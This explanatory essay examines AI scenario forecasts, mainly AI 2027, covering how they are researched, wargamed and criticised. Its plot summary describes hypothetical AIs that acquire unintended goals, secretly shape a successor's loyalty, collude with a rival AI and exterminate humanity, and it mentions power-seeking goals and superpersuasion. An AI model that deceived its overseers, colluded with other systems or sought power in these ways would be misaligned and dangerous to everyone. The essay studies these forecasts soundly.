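# Scenario forecasts of AI: how they are written, why they are published, and how opposing camps use them

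## What a scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story of the future that its authors offer as a guess at what will happen. Several writers have published such stories about artificial intelligence since 2021. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, put it online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Alexander writes a widely read blog. Their story runs from mid-2025 to about 2030 and has two endings, one in which nearly everyone dies and another in which people settle the solar system. It includes details such as vote counts, computing budgets and approval ratings.

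AI 2027 presents its story as the authors' best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. It also concedes that such a concrete story depicts only one of many possible futures. These statements are compatible, but readers can easily miss one of them. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the page "to prevent misunderstandings" about the year in the title. Comparing scenario forecasts with the three things they most resemble clears up much of the confusion.

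### Probability forecasts, scenario planning and fiction

A probability forecast answers a single question with a number. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that some AI system passes a named test by the end of 2027, and anyone can score that forecast after the date has passed. A few hundred scored forecasts make a track record. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, has such a record and ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the forecasting initiative at RAND, an American research institute.

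A scenario forecast comes with no such number for the whole story, but it does contain smaller claims that readers can mark right or wrong. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in a note that the AI agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled non-expert scores 70%. There is no agreed way to combine the results into a grade for the story, and every predicted test score could be right even if the ending is completely wrong.

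Scenario planning is older than the AI essays. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, wrote out how nuclear crises might unfold so that officials would think through wars nobody had fought. Before the oil shock of 1973, Pierre Wack took up the method at the oil company Shell and had managers consider a jump in the oil price. Planners in this tradition describe several contrasting futures without favouring one, and they usually don't assign probabilities. They then ask which of their plans would work in every future.

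Governments and think tanks now do the same for AI. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the British government's Foresight project, presents five futures to help officials test their assumptions. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a workshop at which people from labour unions, industry and civil society imagine themselves in a slow and a fast version of 2030, then work backward to what would have to begin in 2026. The organisers want participants to discuss a shared, concrete future instead of having "an abstract debate about probabilities".

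*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG built them from two questions: whether automated research makes AI improve very fast or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor controls the most advanced AI or many compete.

Read alone, any of CFG's five scenarios could pass for a chapter of *AI 2027*, because it has dates, an invented company and a computing budget. Some of the inputs are even the same. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, companies train their largest public models with well over 10²⁷ arithmetic operations by mid-2026, run short of good data, and stall. In *AI 2027*, the invented company has a model trained with 10²⁷ operations in late 2025, and progress then accelerates. The resemblance is not pure chance, since CFG gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including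 the AI 2027 team. The main difference is that the AI Futures Project backs its storyline, while CFG backs none of its five as the likely one and chose them partly for their diversity, as starting points for policy work.

Speculative fiction can be the hardest form of writing to tell apart from a scenario forecast on the page. Alexander rewrote the AI 2027 team's material to make it engaging, and his co-authors joke that he wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones. AI 2027 also invents its leading American company, "OpenBrain", to avoid singling out a real firm. But a forecaster, unlike a novelist, is wrong if the events described don't happen, and the team asked to be judged as forecasters by inviting critiques and planning prizes for the best rival scenarios.

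Whether a text counts as a scenario forecast depends mostly on what its authors claim for it, and only a little on how it looks. A reader who skips the preface may not be able to tell whether it is one.

### The main AI essays

Two terms recur in all of these essays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work.

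Kokotajlo's first attempt was *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI year by year. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the later scenario on his blog Astral Codex Ten, praises the 2021 post highly but notes some misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected never came. Alexander co-wrote the later scenario, so his praise should carry somewhat less weight.

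*Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a long series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, who extends trends in computing and algorithms to AGI in around 2027. It is an argument with dates but no plot. Rudolf Laine, who blogs as L Rudolf L, published *A History of the Future*, a narrative that runs to 2040, in early 2025. AI 2027 followed in April. CFG's five scenarios, which also begin in mid-2025, are scenario planning written as narratives.

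The investment-research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, in February 2026. In its scenario, AI agents take over well-paid office work, consumer spending collapses, American unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38% from its peak. Van Geelen and Shah called it a thought exercise, not a prediction, though press reports linked it to a real fall in share prices.

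On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to slow down. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the story stipulates that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as the forecasters think it really would. That makes it something like a conditional forecast of what would follow if one government acted wisely.

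Under the strict definition, only Kokotajlo's two predictive stories, and probably Laine's, count as scenario forecasts. The other essays cover the same subject, and all but Aschenbrenner's are also written as narratives.

### The plot of AI 2027

In mid-2025, AI agents do small tasks on a computer and often get them wrong. OpenBrain uses its models for AI research, and by early 2026 a system called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2 for its leading AI company, DeepCent. Agent-3 automates coding in March. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

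Agent-4 has also acquired goals that nobody intended, and it sets out to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers find signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. In October, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues split the story at this decision.

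In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials and the military and then makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two AIs create a joint successor, which kills nearly all humans with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts down Agent-4 and starts a new line of models. The first of these models reason in English that people can read. The line reaches superintelligence in April 2028 under the committee's control. The United States and China sign a treaty, the committee uses its power mostly well, and rockets start launching around 2030.

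### Timelines, modal years and median years

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the level matters as much as the date. AI 2027 puts automated coding in March 2027, and its summary puts superintelligence at the end of that year, so two people could accurately quote different timelines from it.

Most forecasters spread their confidence over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later decades and "never". The modal year is the single most likely year, 2027. The median year is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, 2029. The forecaster sees only a 25% chance of the event happening by the end of 2027, and so thinks it probably won't happen by the end of the modal year.

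The scenario in *AI 2027* shows roughly what its team considered the modal year for AGI, the single most likely one. A footnote explains this and adds that their median is somewhat later, and the note of November 2025 repeats the point at the top of the page. On launch day, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He said they kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would go more slowly. The most likely single year could still be 2027, but that is a much weaker claim than a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027.

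An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that happens when AI systems do AI research and the better systems that result speed up the research further. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. In their scenario, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and about 50 in September.

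The multiplier covers only progress from better methods. More computing power, which accounts for about half of all progress by the forecast's estimate, adds to that. A high multiplier also doesn't remove the limits on what research can find. If human researchers would run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, AI researchers with a multiplier of 100 would run into them after roughly 18 to 37 days.

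### What "polarised reception" can mean

Commentators on AI tend to belong to camps, groups that shared a position before any of their members read the scenario. When people call a scenario's reception polarised, they can mean at least three things, and they shift between these meanings.

A scenario forecast gets a split verdict when some readers call it essential and others call it absurd. The evidence for a split is a set of reviews chosen by a rule that doesn't simply select the loudest. If most reviewers found the early chapters plausible and the later ones doubtful, the verdict was mixed, even if other reviews were extreme.

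Selective citation means quoting the part of a text that supports a position the writer already holds and leaving out the rest. AI 2027 could easily be used this way, since people who want America to race could cite the theft by China and people who want it to stop could cite the extinction. To show that a writer has cited selectively, a critic has to compare the quotation with the passages around it and judge whether the omitted part would have changed the point. The critic also needs something the writer published earlier to establish that the position came first.

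The strongest claim is belief polarisation, which means that readers of the same text end up further apart than they began. Suppose one reader starts out giving AI catastrophe a 5% chance and another gives it 60%. They would polarise if reading the text moved them to something like 2% and 70%. If it moved them to 10% and 55%, they would be closer together, even if they still published angry reviews disagreeing about the text.

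Reviews and quotations cannot show whether a scenario forecast changed readers' opinions, because they record what people wrote afterwards, not what they believed before. A researcher would have to ask the same people the same question before and after reading. Because AI news also changes opinions, the researcher would need a randomly chosen comparison group that read something else.

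## Why authors publish dated stories about AI

AI 2027 comes with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines and the goals of future AI systems. Readers can use these without the story, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors could have published the forecasts alone. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in a mid-2025 interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that the whole project took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

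Kokotajlo was partly finishing an earlier project. According to Astral Codex Ten, his 2021 post promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him a year later and he couldn't speculate freely in public while he worked there. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. He and Lifland also argue that anyone who thinks about AI should write such stories, though some of their reasons are stronger than others.

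### Learning by writing

Kokotajlo recommends writing a scenario even to people who have only two hours for it. An author who goes year by year has to say what happens next, and so notices consequences that a general view of the future leaves out. When he wrote his 2021 post, more than a year before ChatGPT, he reached a point where everyone was talking to chatbots, and he had to decide what the chatbots would say when asked about their feelings and opinions. He guessed that companies would train them to repeat a party line and make them dull, and that users would then demand more personality. He called this section "chatbot class consciousness", and says he wouldn't have thought about the matter without writing the story.

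His favourite example from AI 2027 came up in a wargame the team ran while drafting it. The players had very capable AIs design a lie detector that works on people. Two countries could then agree to a treaty that neither would otherwise have trusted, because both leaderships could be questioned every day about cheating. The president also used the machine to test people's loyalty, found that some had been pretending, and set off a coup and a countercoup.

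The team also learned from failed drafts. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they tried for a while to write a good ending in which a pause of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers want it to have. They couldn't find a version with realistic geopolitics. AI 2040 includes a long delay only because they assumed that the US would choose wisely.

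These examples show that writing a scenario can produce new ideas, but not that it improves forecasts. A story's conclusions depend on its assumptions, and the lie detector matters only if AI becomes good enough at research to invent one. A team that can't write a plausible happy ending may just not have thought of one. The new ideas are also a reason to write a scenario, whether or not it is published. While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote one privately and realised that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have an interest in calling for safety rules.

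### Dates that critics can check

Readers can hold experts accountable only for views they publish. Kokotajlo thinks some experts avoid writing scenarios so that nobody can criticise them later. If they did write them, it would be easier to tell who understood the field and who only seemed to.

His team put money behind this. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds on an important forecast, and it invites bets. Within weeks, Kokotajlo and colleagues had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI won't reach their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 will turn out less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, risking $800 to win $100. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 89% sure of winning, yet the team joked in its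 write-up that it was basically giving him money.

Although the story makes many claims, most of the other bets that sceptics offered were essentially about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028.

The rest of the scenario is hard to check. *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a recorded conversation between Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang for Reboot, raised this problem soon after AI 2027 came out. Huang studies the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dai guessed that if an event dated November 2025 didn't happen, the authors would say that the general trend still fit. She also said that anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right, and can later argue that those were the ones that mattered. Kulveit's bet partly avoids this problem because it names a date and a pool of judges in advance. The scenario as a whole has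 no such arrangement.

Readers can also be unfairly harsh. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, expected a backlash against the scenario, mainly because most people aren't used to reading predictions. He wished its authors had forecast the backlash more visibly. Kokotajlo also expects 2027 to be "a mess", with some predictions right, some wrong, and a lot of people pointing at the wrong ones.

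### Finding where two people disagree

Two people can argue about "AI risk" in general for hours without finding where they disagree. Kokotajlo says that if each writes a dated story, they can look for the point where the stories diverge. Both might expect the same next three years, after which one expects an intelligence explosion and the other expects AI to change the economy slowly. They then know what they disagree about and roughly when they'll find out who was right. His group has run sessions in which everyone writes for three hours and reads for another hour. At one session, they taped the stories to a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest.

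Comparing dated stories can exaggerate how much their writers disagree. If two people both think an intelligence explosion has a 50% chance of happening, but one writes a story that includes it and the other writes a story that doesn't, they will seem to disagree completely. To avoid this, each writer has to say how likely the turning point is, which brings back the numbers that the story was meant to replace.

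One scenario is sometimes enough to start a detailed debate. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, who had written no scenario of his own, doubted that systems that do very well on coding tests would soon be as good at real work. Lifland replied in the comments, and the two quickly got down to specifics. For instance, the host thought that specialist companies own data the AIs would need and would limit access to it.

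### Reaching people

Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to read it to the end. He thought it crazy that nobody had written a realistic one about AGI and superintelligence. Many people said that an AI takeover might happen, but they didn't work out what it would look like.

Almost a million people visited the story's website in the first few weeks, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the story. Lifland says it got about the 90th percentile of the attention he had expected, and he credits much of that to Alexander's rewriting.

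Even a widely read scenario may not reach the right people. In the forum discussion *ai 2040 plan a thread*, a reader of the later scenario had "always struggled to understand" whom these pieces are for, since much of the content seemed too strange for politicians. Huang similarly thought newcomers would find the last chapters of AI 2027 too much like science fiction, while people who already work on AI would learn little about what to do. Some who share the authors' worries would rather they spent the time meeting officials. At least one politician, Vance, has read such a scenario, though that doesn't show what he thought of it.

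The pseudonymous blogger titotal thinks nobody should popularise forecasts like AI 2027, according to *the practical value of flawed models*, a reply to his critique. He objects that people make serious life decisions based on a weak model attached to a science-fiction story, and he prefers plans that would still work if the forecast were badly wrong. If he is right about the model, good storytelling makes things worse by spreading the model's errors to more people.

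### One sample from a wide distribution

Defenders of scenarios make a more careful case for storytelling. They say a forecaster considers a wide range of futures possible, depending on many unknowns. This is very hard to explain to outsiders, because most people don't want to hear about the unknowns and how they interact, and ask instead for a story of how events could unfold. So the forecaster chooses one future from the range and writes it up in full. The details make it concrete, and nobody should expect them to be correct.

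Similarly, a table of average temperatures and snowfall covers all of a city's winters, but a diary of one January shows how the cold, snow and traffic combine. However, someone who has read only the diary can't tell whether that January was typical.

Lifland says the AI 2027 team tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions, then chose specific details they knew were individually unlikely, so the scenario isn't a random draw from possible futures. He points out that if a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month and the author always writes the more likely outcome, the event never happens, however many months the story covers. He thinks the team probably should have included more wild events.

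In *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, an early rival scenario by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that they had left each shock out of their own story because it was less likely than not, at perhaps 30%, though at least one of the three would probably happen. If the shocks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Leaving out all three made AI progress look faster in their story, even though they expected at least one to happen.

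In one forum exchange, a sceptic raised a more basic objection to the single path. He described the future as a cloud of uncertainty that gets harder to map the further ahead one looks, so to write a detailed scenario he would have to pretend to be more confident in one model of events than he was. A defender of scenarios replied that he also pictured a wide array of possible futures, but liked writing scenarios anyway. Another participant thought a story was still the easiest way to find out which of the sceptic's assumptions were implausible.

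The two sides mostly agree about the future, but they disagree about whether readers will mistake the one path they see for the whole forecast. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news in 2025 that some readers made this mistake but most didn't seem to. Lifland later said that people fixed on the year 2027 more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the title, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

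Kokotajlo's remedy is to write more scenarios, so that readers are less likely to mistake any one of them for a prophecy. In 2025 the team was planning to add two branches to AI 2027, which would have given it four endings. The team instead published its recommendations as a separate story, AI 2040.

### Advocacy presented as forecasting

Huang's main complaint is that the story plays down human choice. She argues that the authors' emphasis on their credentials and accuracy makes the story seem inevitable to people who haven't thought much about AI. If they want to avoid the outcome, she says, they should point to the places where someone could change it. Instead, she found a smooth narrative in which the fate of the world depends on a 6–4 committee vote. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found it discouraging. She also disliked what she called mixed signals, with the authors claiming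 to be very good forecasters and then saying that anything could happen.

Dai couldn't tell what the authors wanted done. Both critics would have preferred a version that marked the turning points and said what a government or company could do at each. Other critics go further. Sun reports that one thinks scenarios and expert surveys both pass off advocacy as evidence. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, calls the piece a thriller "crafted to look like science". The project's page thanks him for reviewing the text.

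Kokotajlo replies that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while he was trying to guess what would happen. The team had no particular lesson in mind. They settled the events first, and Alexander's more engaging prose came afterwards. In a footnote that a commenter quotes in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, the authors say that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, but that they themselves "emphatically are not doing this". Huang says Kokotajlo also told her that recommendations would come later and would make more sense once people saw where things were heading by default.

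The forecast seems sincere. Sun doubts many of the predictions, but she takes the dates as a sign that the authors mean them, because they will look foolish if they are wrong. A pure advocate would have been vaguer. Still, accuracy wasn't the only thing that shaped the content. One of Lifland's several reasons for the second ending is that it would appeal to a wider range of people. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. The race ending shows extinction all the same. A forecaster can defend choosing one of two about equally likely outcomes, but extinction was also the more frightening one, and readers of the story don't see that the odds were close to even.

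Huang seems right on the narrower point that the story gives people little to do. AI 2040 does recommend a course of action, but readers have to work out which parts of the story the authors want to happen and which they included because they thought them realistic.

### Do critics owe a scenario of their own?

*AI 2027* offered $2,500 for any high-quality rival story, to encourage people who disagreed to write their own. It named three earlier pieces that would have met the bar, including Laine's *A History of the Future*. About 15 entries came in, and Kokotajlo described most as very low quality. In one, everything stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly breaks out of its data centre. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves to global governance. Others skip large parts of the timeline.

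Kokotajlo was judging his own rivals, mainly on plausibility, so entries that started from very different assumptions were at a disadvantage. Lifland was still disappointed in 2026, because he had expected AI 2027 to prompt more good work that built on it, given how much attention it received, and little appeared.

Kokotajlo explains the shortage by saying that many people at AI companies expect something like AI 2027 but are too busy making it happen to write about it. He would most like to hear from the optimists. He had just read a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave dates but said little about how to make AI safe or who would control it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave no dates and assumed that someone had already solved alignment.

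He has also asked individual critics to write their own scenarios, and people who follow this debate disagree about whether that is fair. One defender compared AI 2027 to redecorating a shared room that had needed it for years. If one housemate finally does the work and the others complain about the colour, the defender argued, he can fairly ask them to paint a wall. An opponent answered that a housemate who is allergic to the new plants has a valid complaint whether or not he paints anything. Others said that a full scenario is a lot to ask of someone who objects to one step, and that the demand may drive useful critics away.

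The evidence here supports the opponents, because critics have corrected the timelines model without writing a rival story. Lifland says that Peter Johnson led him to notice problems in the model, though Johnson never wrote a long post about it, and that titotal's critique led the team to adjust it. The project's own bounties also pay people for finding a single error.

Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* takes a middle course, listing expectations without a plot. He predicts, for example, that large language models will still reason in text and that people will broadly acknowledge that the models are plateauing. Anyone can check whether these predictions were right, and they took far less work to write than a scenario. A critic who disputes one step in AI 2027 need only argue against that step, but someone who says the whole thing will turn out fine, and wants others to rely on that claim,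 should provide at least a list like Lunt's.

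## How a scenario is researched and written

Some steps in AI 2027 are extensions of measured trends, some came from games its authors played, and the rest are guesses. Anyone who wants to dispute a step needs to know which kind it is. The three kinds read much the same in the finished story, but the authors have said enough about their procedure for a reader to tell which kind most steps are.

In an interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo first said that AI 2027 took five people more than half a year, and later said it took five people a whole year. That puts the total somewhere between two and a half and five person-years. The lower estimate seems more plausible, because he and Lifland worked alone for the first couple of months. Kokotajlo had spent roughly two months at half time on What 2026 Looks Like, or one month of full-time work, so AI 2027 took at least 30 times as much effort.

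### Trends first, then one period at a time

Kokotajlo and colleagues began with quantities that have grown steadily for years, above all computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the training of their fictional Agent-1 takes 200 times as many. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the story give many more such figures. OpenBrain's data centres of late 2025 have cost $100 billion and draw 2 gigawatts of power. The predicted score on OSWorld rises from 65% in mid-2025 to 80% later in the story, when AI agents also match top human experts on well-defined research tasks that take eight hours.

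Extrapolation needs a past record, and there is barely one for AI systems that speed up AI research. AI 2027 estimates that such systems will make AI research progress four times as fast in March 2027, and calls this figure an "uncertain best guess".

They used the trends as a frame and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the period after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. The published version is based on a draft from December 2024. Writing in chronological order stops authors from skipping the awkward years, which was one of Kokotajlo's complaints about the rival entries. But a mistake in the 2025 section also affects everything they write about 2027.

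The team had no trend or model to guide its political forecasts. An early draft had SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, becoming law. The bill failed, and the published story has no meaningful regulation at all, which Kokotajlo describes as reading the tea leaves. The team avoided choosing between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump because the 2024 election would be over before they published. They asked think-tank staff, congressional staffers and other policy people in Washington who would win in 2028, found that nobody knew, and chose JD Vance. Kokotajlo isn't even confident that Vance will run. Some details had even less basis. The team names the type of government contract that OpenBrain signs, but admits in a footnote that they picked one "for the sake of concreteness".

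This is a bigger weakness than it may look, because the scenario's ending depends on politics. A committee vote decides whether humanity survives, while the team's best numbers are about chips and electricity.

### Wargames

When the authors reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped writing and played wargames to get ideas for what could happen next. The AI Futures Project has since run its game for researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. The game lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, each pursuing the goals of a particular role. It begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

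The organisers start there because they consider it the last point in their story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. By the team's own account, both endings and the last few months before the committee vote are much more speculative than the earlier parts.

Someone writing a scenario alone can easily forget that Chinese leaders would respond to an American move. In a wargame, a player acts for China and makes that response. Games also produce ideas that nobody planned, such as the lie detectors that made a treaty possible and set off a coup. The team considered publishing the events of one game as the scenario, but decided to write its own story and borrow from the games.

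The games are less useful for judging how likely the story is. Most end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate into a world war. The organisers give no percentages, and Max Harms of MIRI encouraged Kokotajlo to compile some from his notes. The number of games is also unclear. The story's front page says about 25 informed it, while the project's "About Us" page says "more than a dozen" did and that the team has run over 30 in total. Even good statistics would be weak evidence of the story's likelihood, because the games' premise already includes a superhuman coder, and people who spend four hours playing probably take that premise more seriously than most.

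### Comments and supplements

The team sent drafts out for comment several times. In the largest round, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people commented, including dozens of AI policy specialists and dozens of technical specialists. The team then spent a couple of months revising. A review this wide should catch factual errors and claims that a specialist would find silly. The reviewers didn't necessarily support the scenario, and Marcus attacked it after reading a draft.

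AI 2027 also has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (how quickly AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence), the goals of future AIs, and security against theft. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says many readers missed them, though they turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Readers who do find them may assume that the team built five models and then based the scenario on the results.

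It didn't happen in that order. Kokotajlo later compared memories with Lifland and explained in a forum discussion that they had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, editing each in light of the other. How much a supplement shaped the story varied a lot:

- They made a first version of the compute forecast in early 2024 and copied its results, and those of later versions, directly into the story.
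- Early work on AI goals led them to give their fictional AIs aims such as gaining power and resources, which are useful for almost any other purpose.
- The security forecast was partly a check. It confirmed that China could probably steal the model and helped them decide on details such as the cyberattacks.
- Takeoff modelling helped them choose the milestones and the progress multipliers. They couldn't remember whether it had also changed how fast the milestones arrive.
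- They first chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's own median, which rested on general arguments and a very crude version of the later timelines model. The finished model, along with some new evidence, was what later moved his median to 2028.

Oliver Habryka, whose team built the website, described the timelines supplement as a rough sanity check that only vaguely informed the story. Kokotajlo thought this was somewhat accurate but understated the supplements' importance. He said he and his coauthors would have rewritten the scenario if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

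Several critics have found errors in the timelines model. These errors weaken one check on the date but leave the original reasons for choosing it intact. Those reasons were largely one experienced forecaster's judgment, and the model's equations can make the date seem better supported than it was.

The takeoff forecast also depends partly on judgment. Sceptics argue that researchers need computing power for experiments, so adding thousands of AI researchers without more chips won't help much. According to Alexander, the team responded by listing ways intelligence could save computing power and by asking AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and the same chips. Most said they would work somewhat faster, which is some evidence against a complete bottleneck, but they were guessing about a situation none of them had been in.

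### The rewriting and the second ending

Alexander rewrote the text several times while the rest of the team dealt with the comments and the website. His rewriting made the story much easier to read, but it also gave it the same confident tone throughout, so readers can't tell where the team was unsure or disagreed.

For example, the authors debated whether to include "superpersuasion", the idea that an AI could become more persuasive than any human, and weakly predicted that it is possible. Alexander doubts that AIs would automate the economy as fast as they do in the story. In the Second World War, Ford built the Willow Run bomber factory and was producing a plane an hour there within three years of the government's request. The story has superintelligent AIs manage a comparable industrial conversion in one year. Alexander remained sceptical but deferred to his co-authors because he had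 only "vague heuristics" to set against their research, and the story presents the fast conversion without qualification.

AI 2027 has two endings. Its authors say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome when they wrote the first, the race ending. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, which took several attempts. They found it harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

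Harms calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two and says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He expects disaster himself, so he was likely to find the race ending more realistic, but the way the authors worked gives his view some support. In the race ending they kept asking what would happen next, while in the slowdown ending they also had to ask what would need to happen for things to go well. The two endings are therefore not necessarily equally good forecasts, even though they appear side by side.

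### A story without accidents

Harms has a more general objection to writing a scenario by choosing the most plausible next step each time. In his MIRI essay, he compares this method to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine every stage going to plan. Builders know that something will go wrong even if they can't say what. Over a few years of AI development, there might be tariffs on chips, a war over Taiwan, a criminal case against an important chief executive, or drastic regulation. Some surprises would speed AI up, but Harms thinks the worst ones could slow it down more than the best ones could speed it up. He concludes that the scenario is "unrealistically smooth" and that people will look back on it as too fast.

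He also sees why the problem is hard to fix. Adding a few strange events would make the story more like real history, but each event would probably be wrong.

A commenter on the essay thought that even the single most likely story of three years should contain some obstacle. A reply gave a counterexample. Suppose there are eight possible obstacles, each with a 10% chance of being the only one to occur, and a 20% chance that none occurs. There is then an 80% chance of an obstacle, but the story without one is still the most likely, because it is twice as likely as the story with any particular obstacle.

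The authors accept much of this, as they did when Yitzi's rival scenario included the shocks they had left out. In the discussion of the MIRI essay, one of them agreed that they perhaps should have made it clearer that they expected slower progress than the story shows. But he worried that more caveats would have made them less credible to readers outside forecasting, and he pointed out that the first footnote already gave this caveat.

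The scenario does include one shock. In February 2027 AI becomes the White House's second priority, and a footnote gives the first as "whatever crisis is happening at the time". But this crisis doesn't delay anything. Having it set back progress, by a few months for example, would have answered Harms without requiring a guess about what the crisis was.

### Starting from the drivers instead

The think tank CFG accounts for surprises by writing several futures. It developed its five scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. The researchers first listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept the nine that seemed most independent of each other.

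They turned each factor into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For instance, the answer on automated research is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole AI research and development process at least threefold. Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. Longer lists quickly produce too many combinations to go through by hand. Convergence Analysis, a group that promotes scenario planning for AI governance, describes a study with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations.

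CFG's team reduced the 512 combinations by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that didn't fit together. They ruled out an arms race between America and China without automated AI research, because they thought governments would escalate only if research were accelerating. That rule removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which they drafted year by year.

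Twenty outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, then helped to revise the drafts. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations. In the first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict, but some reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff. CFG kept both as separate endings, which it could not have done if it had to pick the likelier one.

This method lets CFG include an invasion of Taiwan in one ending without claiming that it will probably happen. CFG also wrote its stories first and then chose growth rates to fit them, whereas Kokotajlo's team used a compute forecast to help write its story. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in CFG's slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in its fastest.

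CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. Judgments about likelihood still affected which scenarios it wrote, because the team discarded combinations it found implausible, along with some it found plausible but less relevant to policymakers. In the five scenarios, powerful AI models that anyone can download appear only alongside large-scale misuse, although CFG says that downloadable models without such misuse are not unlikely. The scenarios may therefore contain more trouble than the future will, and readers can't infer how likely a feature is from the number of scenarios that include it.

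### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project later adapted its method to test policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes trying to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better. If nobody can write one, the team thinks the policy is probably flawed.

For example, one proposal would make AI companies legally liable for harm. The team puts it into the AI 2027 story at the point where OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Liability might have stopped some risky product launches earlier, but it doesn't help much with that choice. A supporter could reply that the law is meant for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI. The team accepts that reply because the two sides would then know which future they disagree about.

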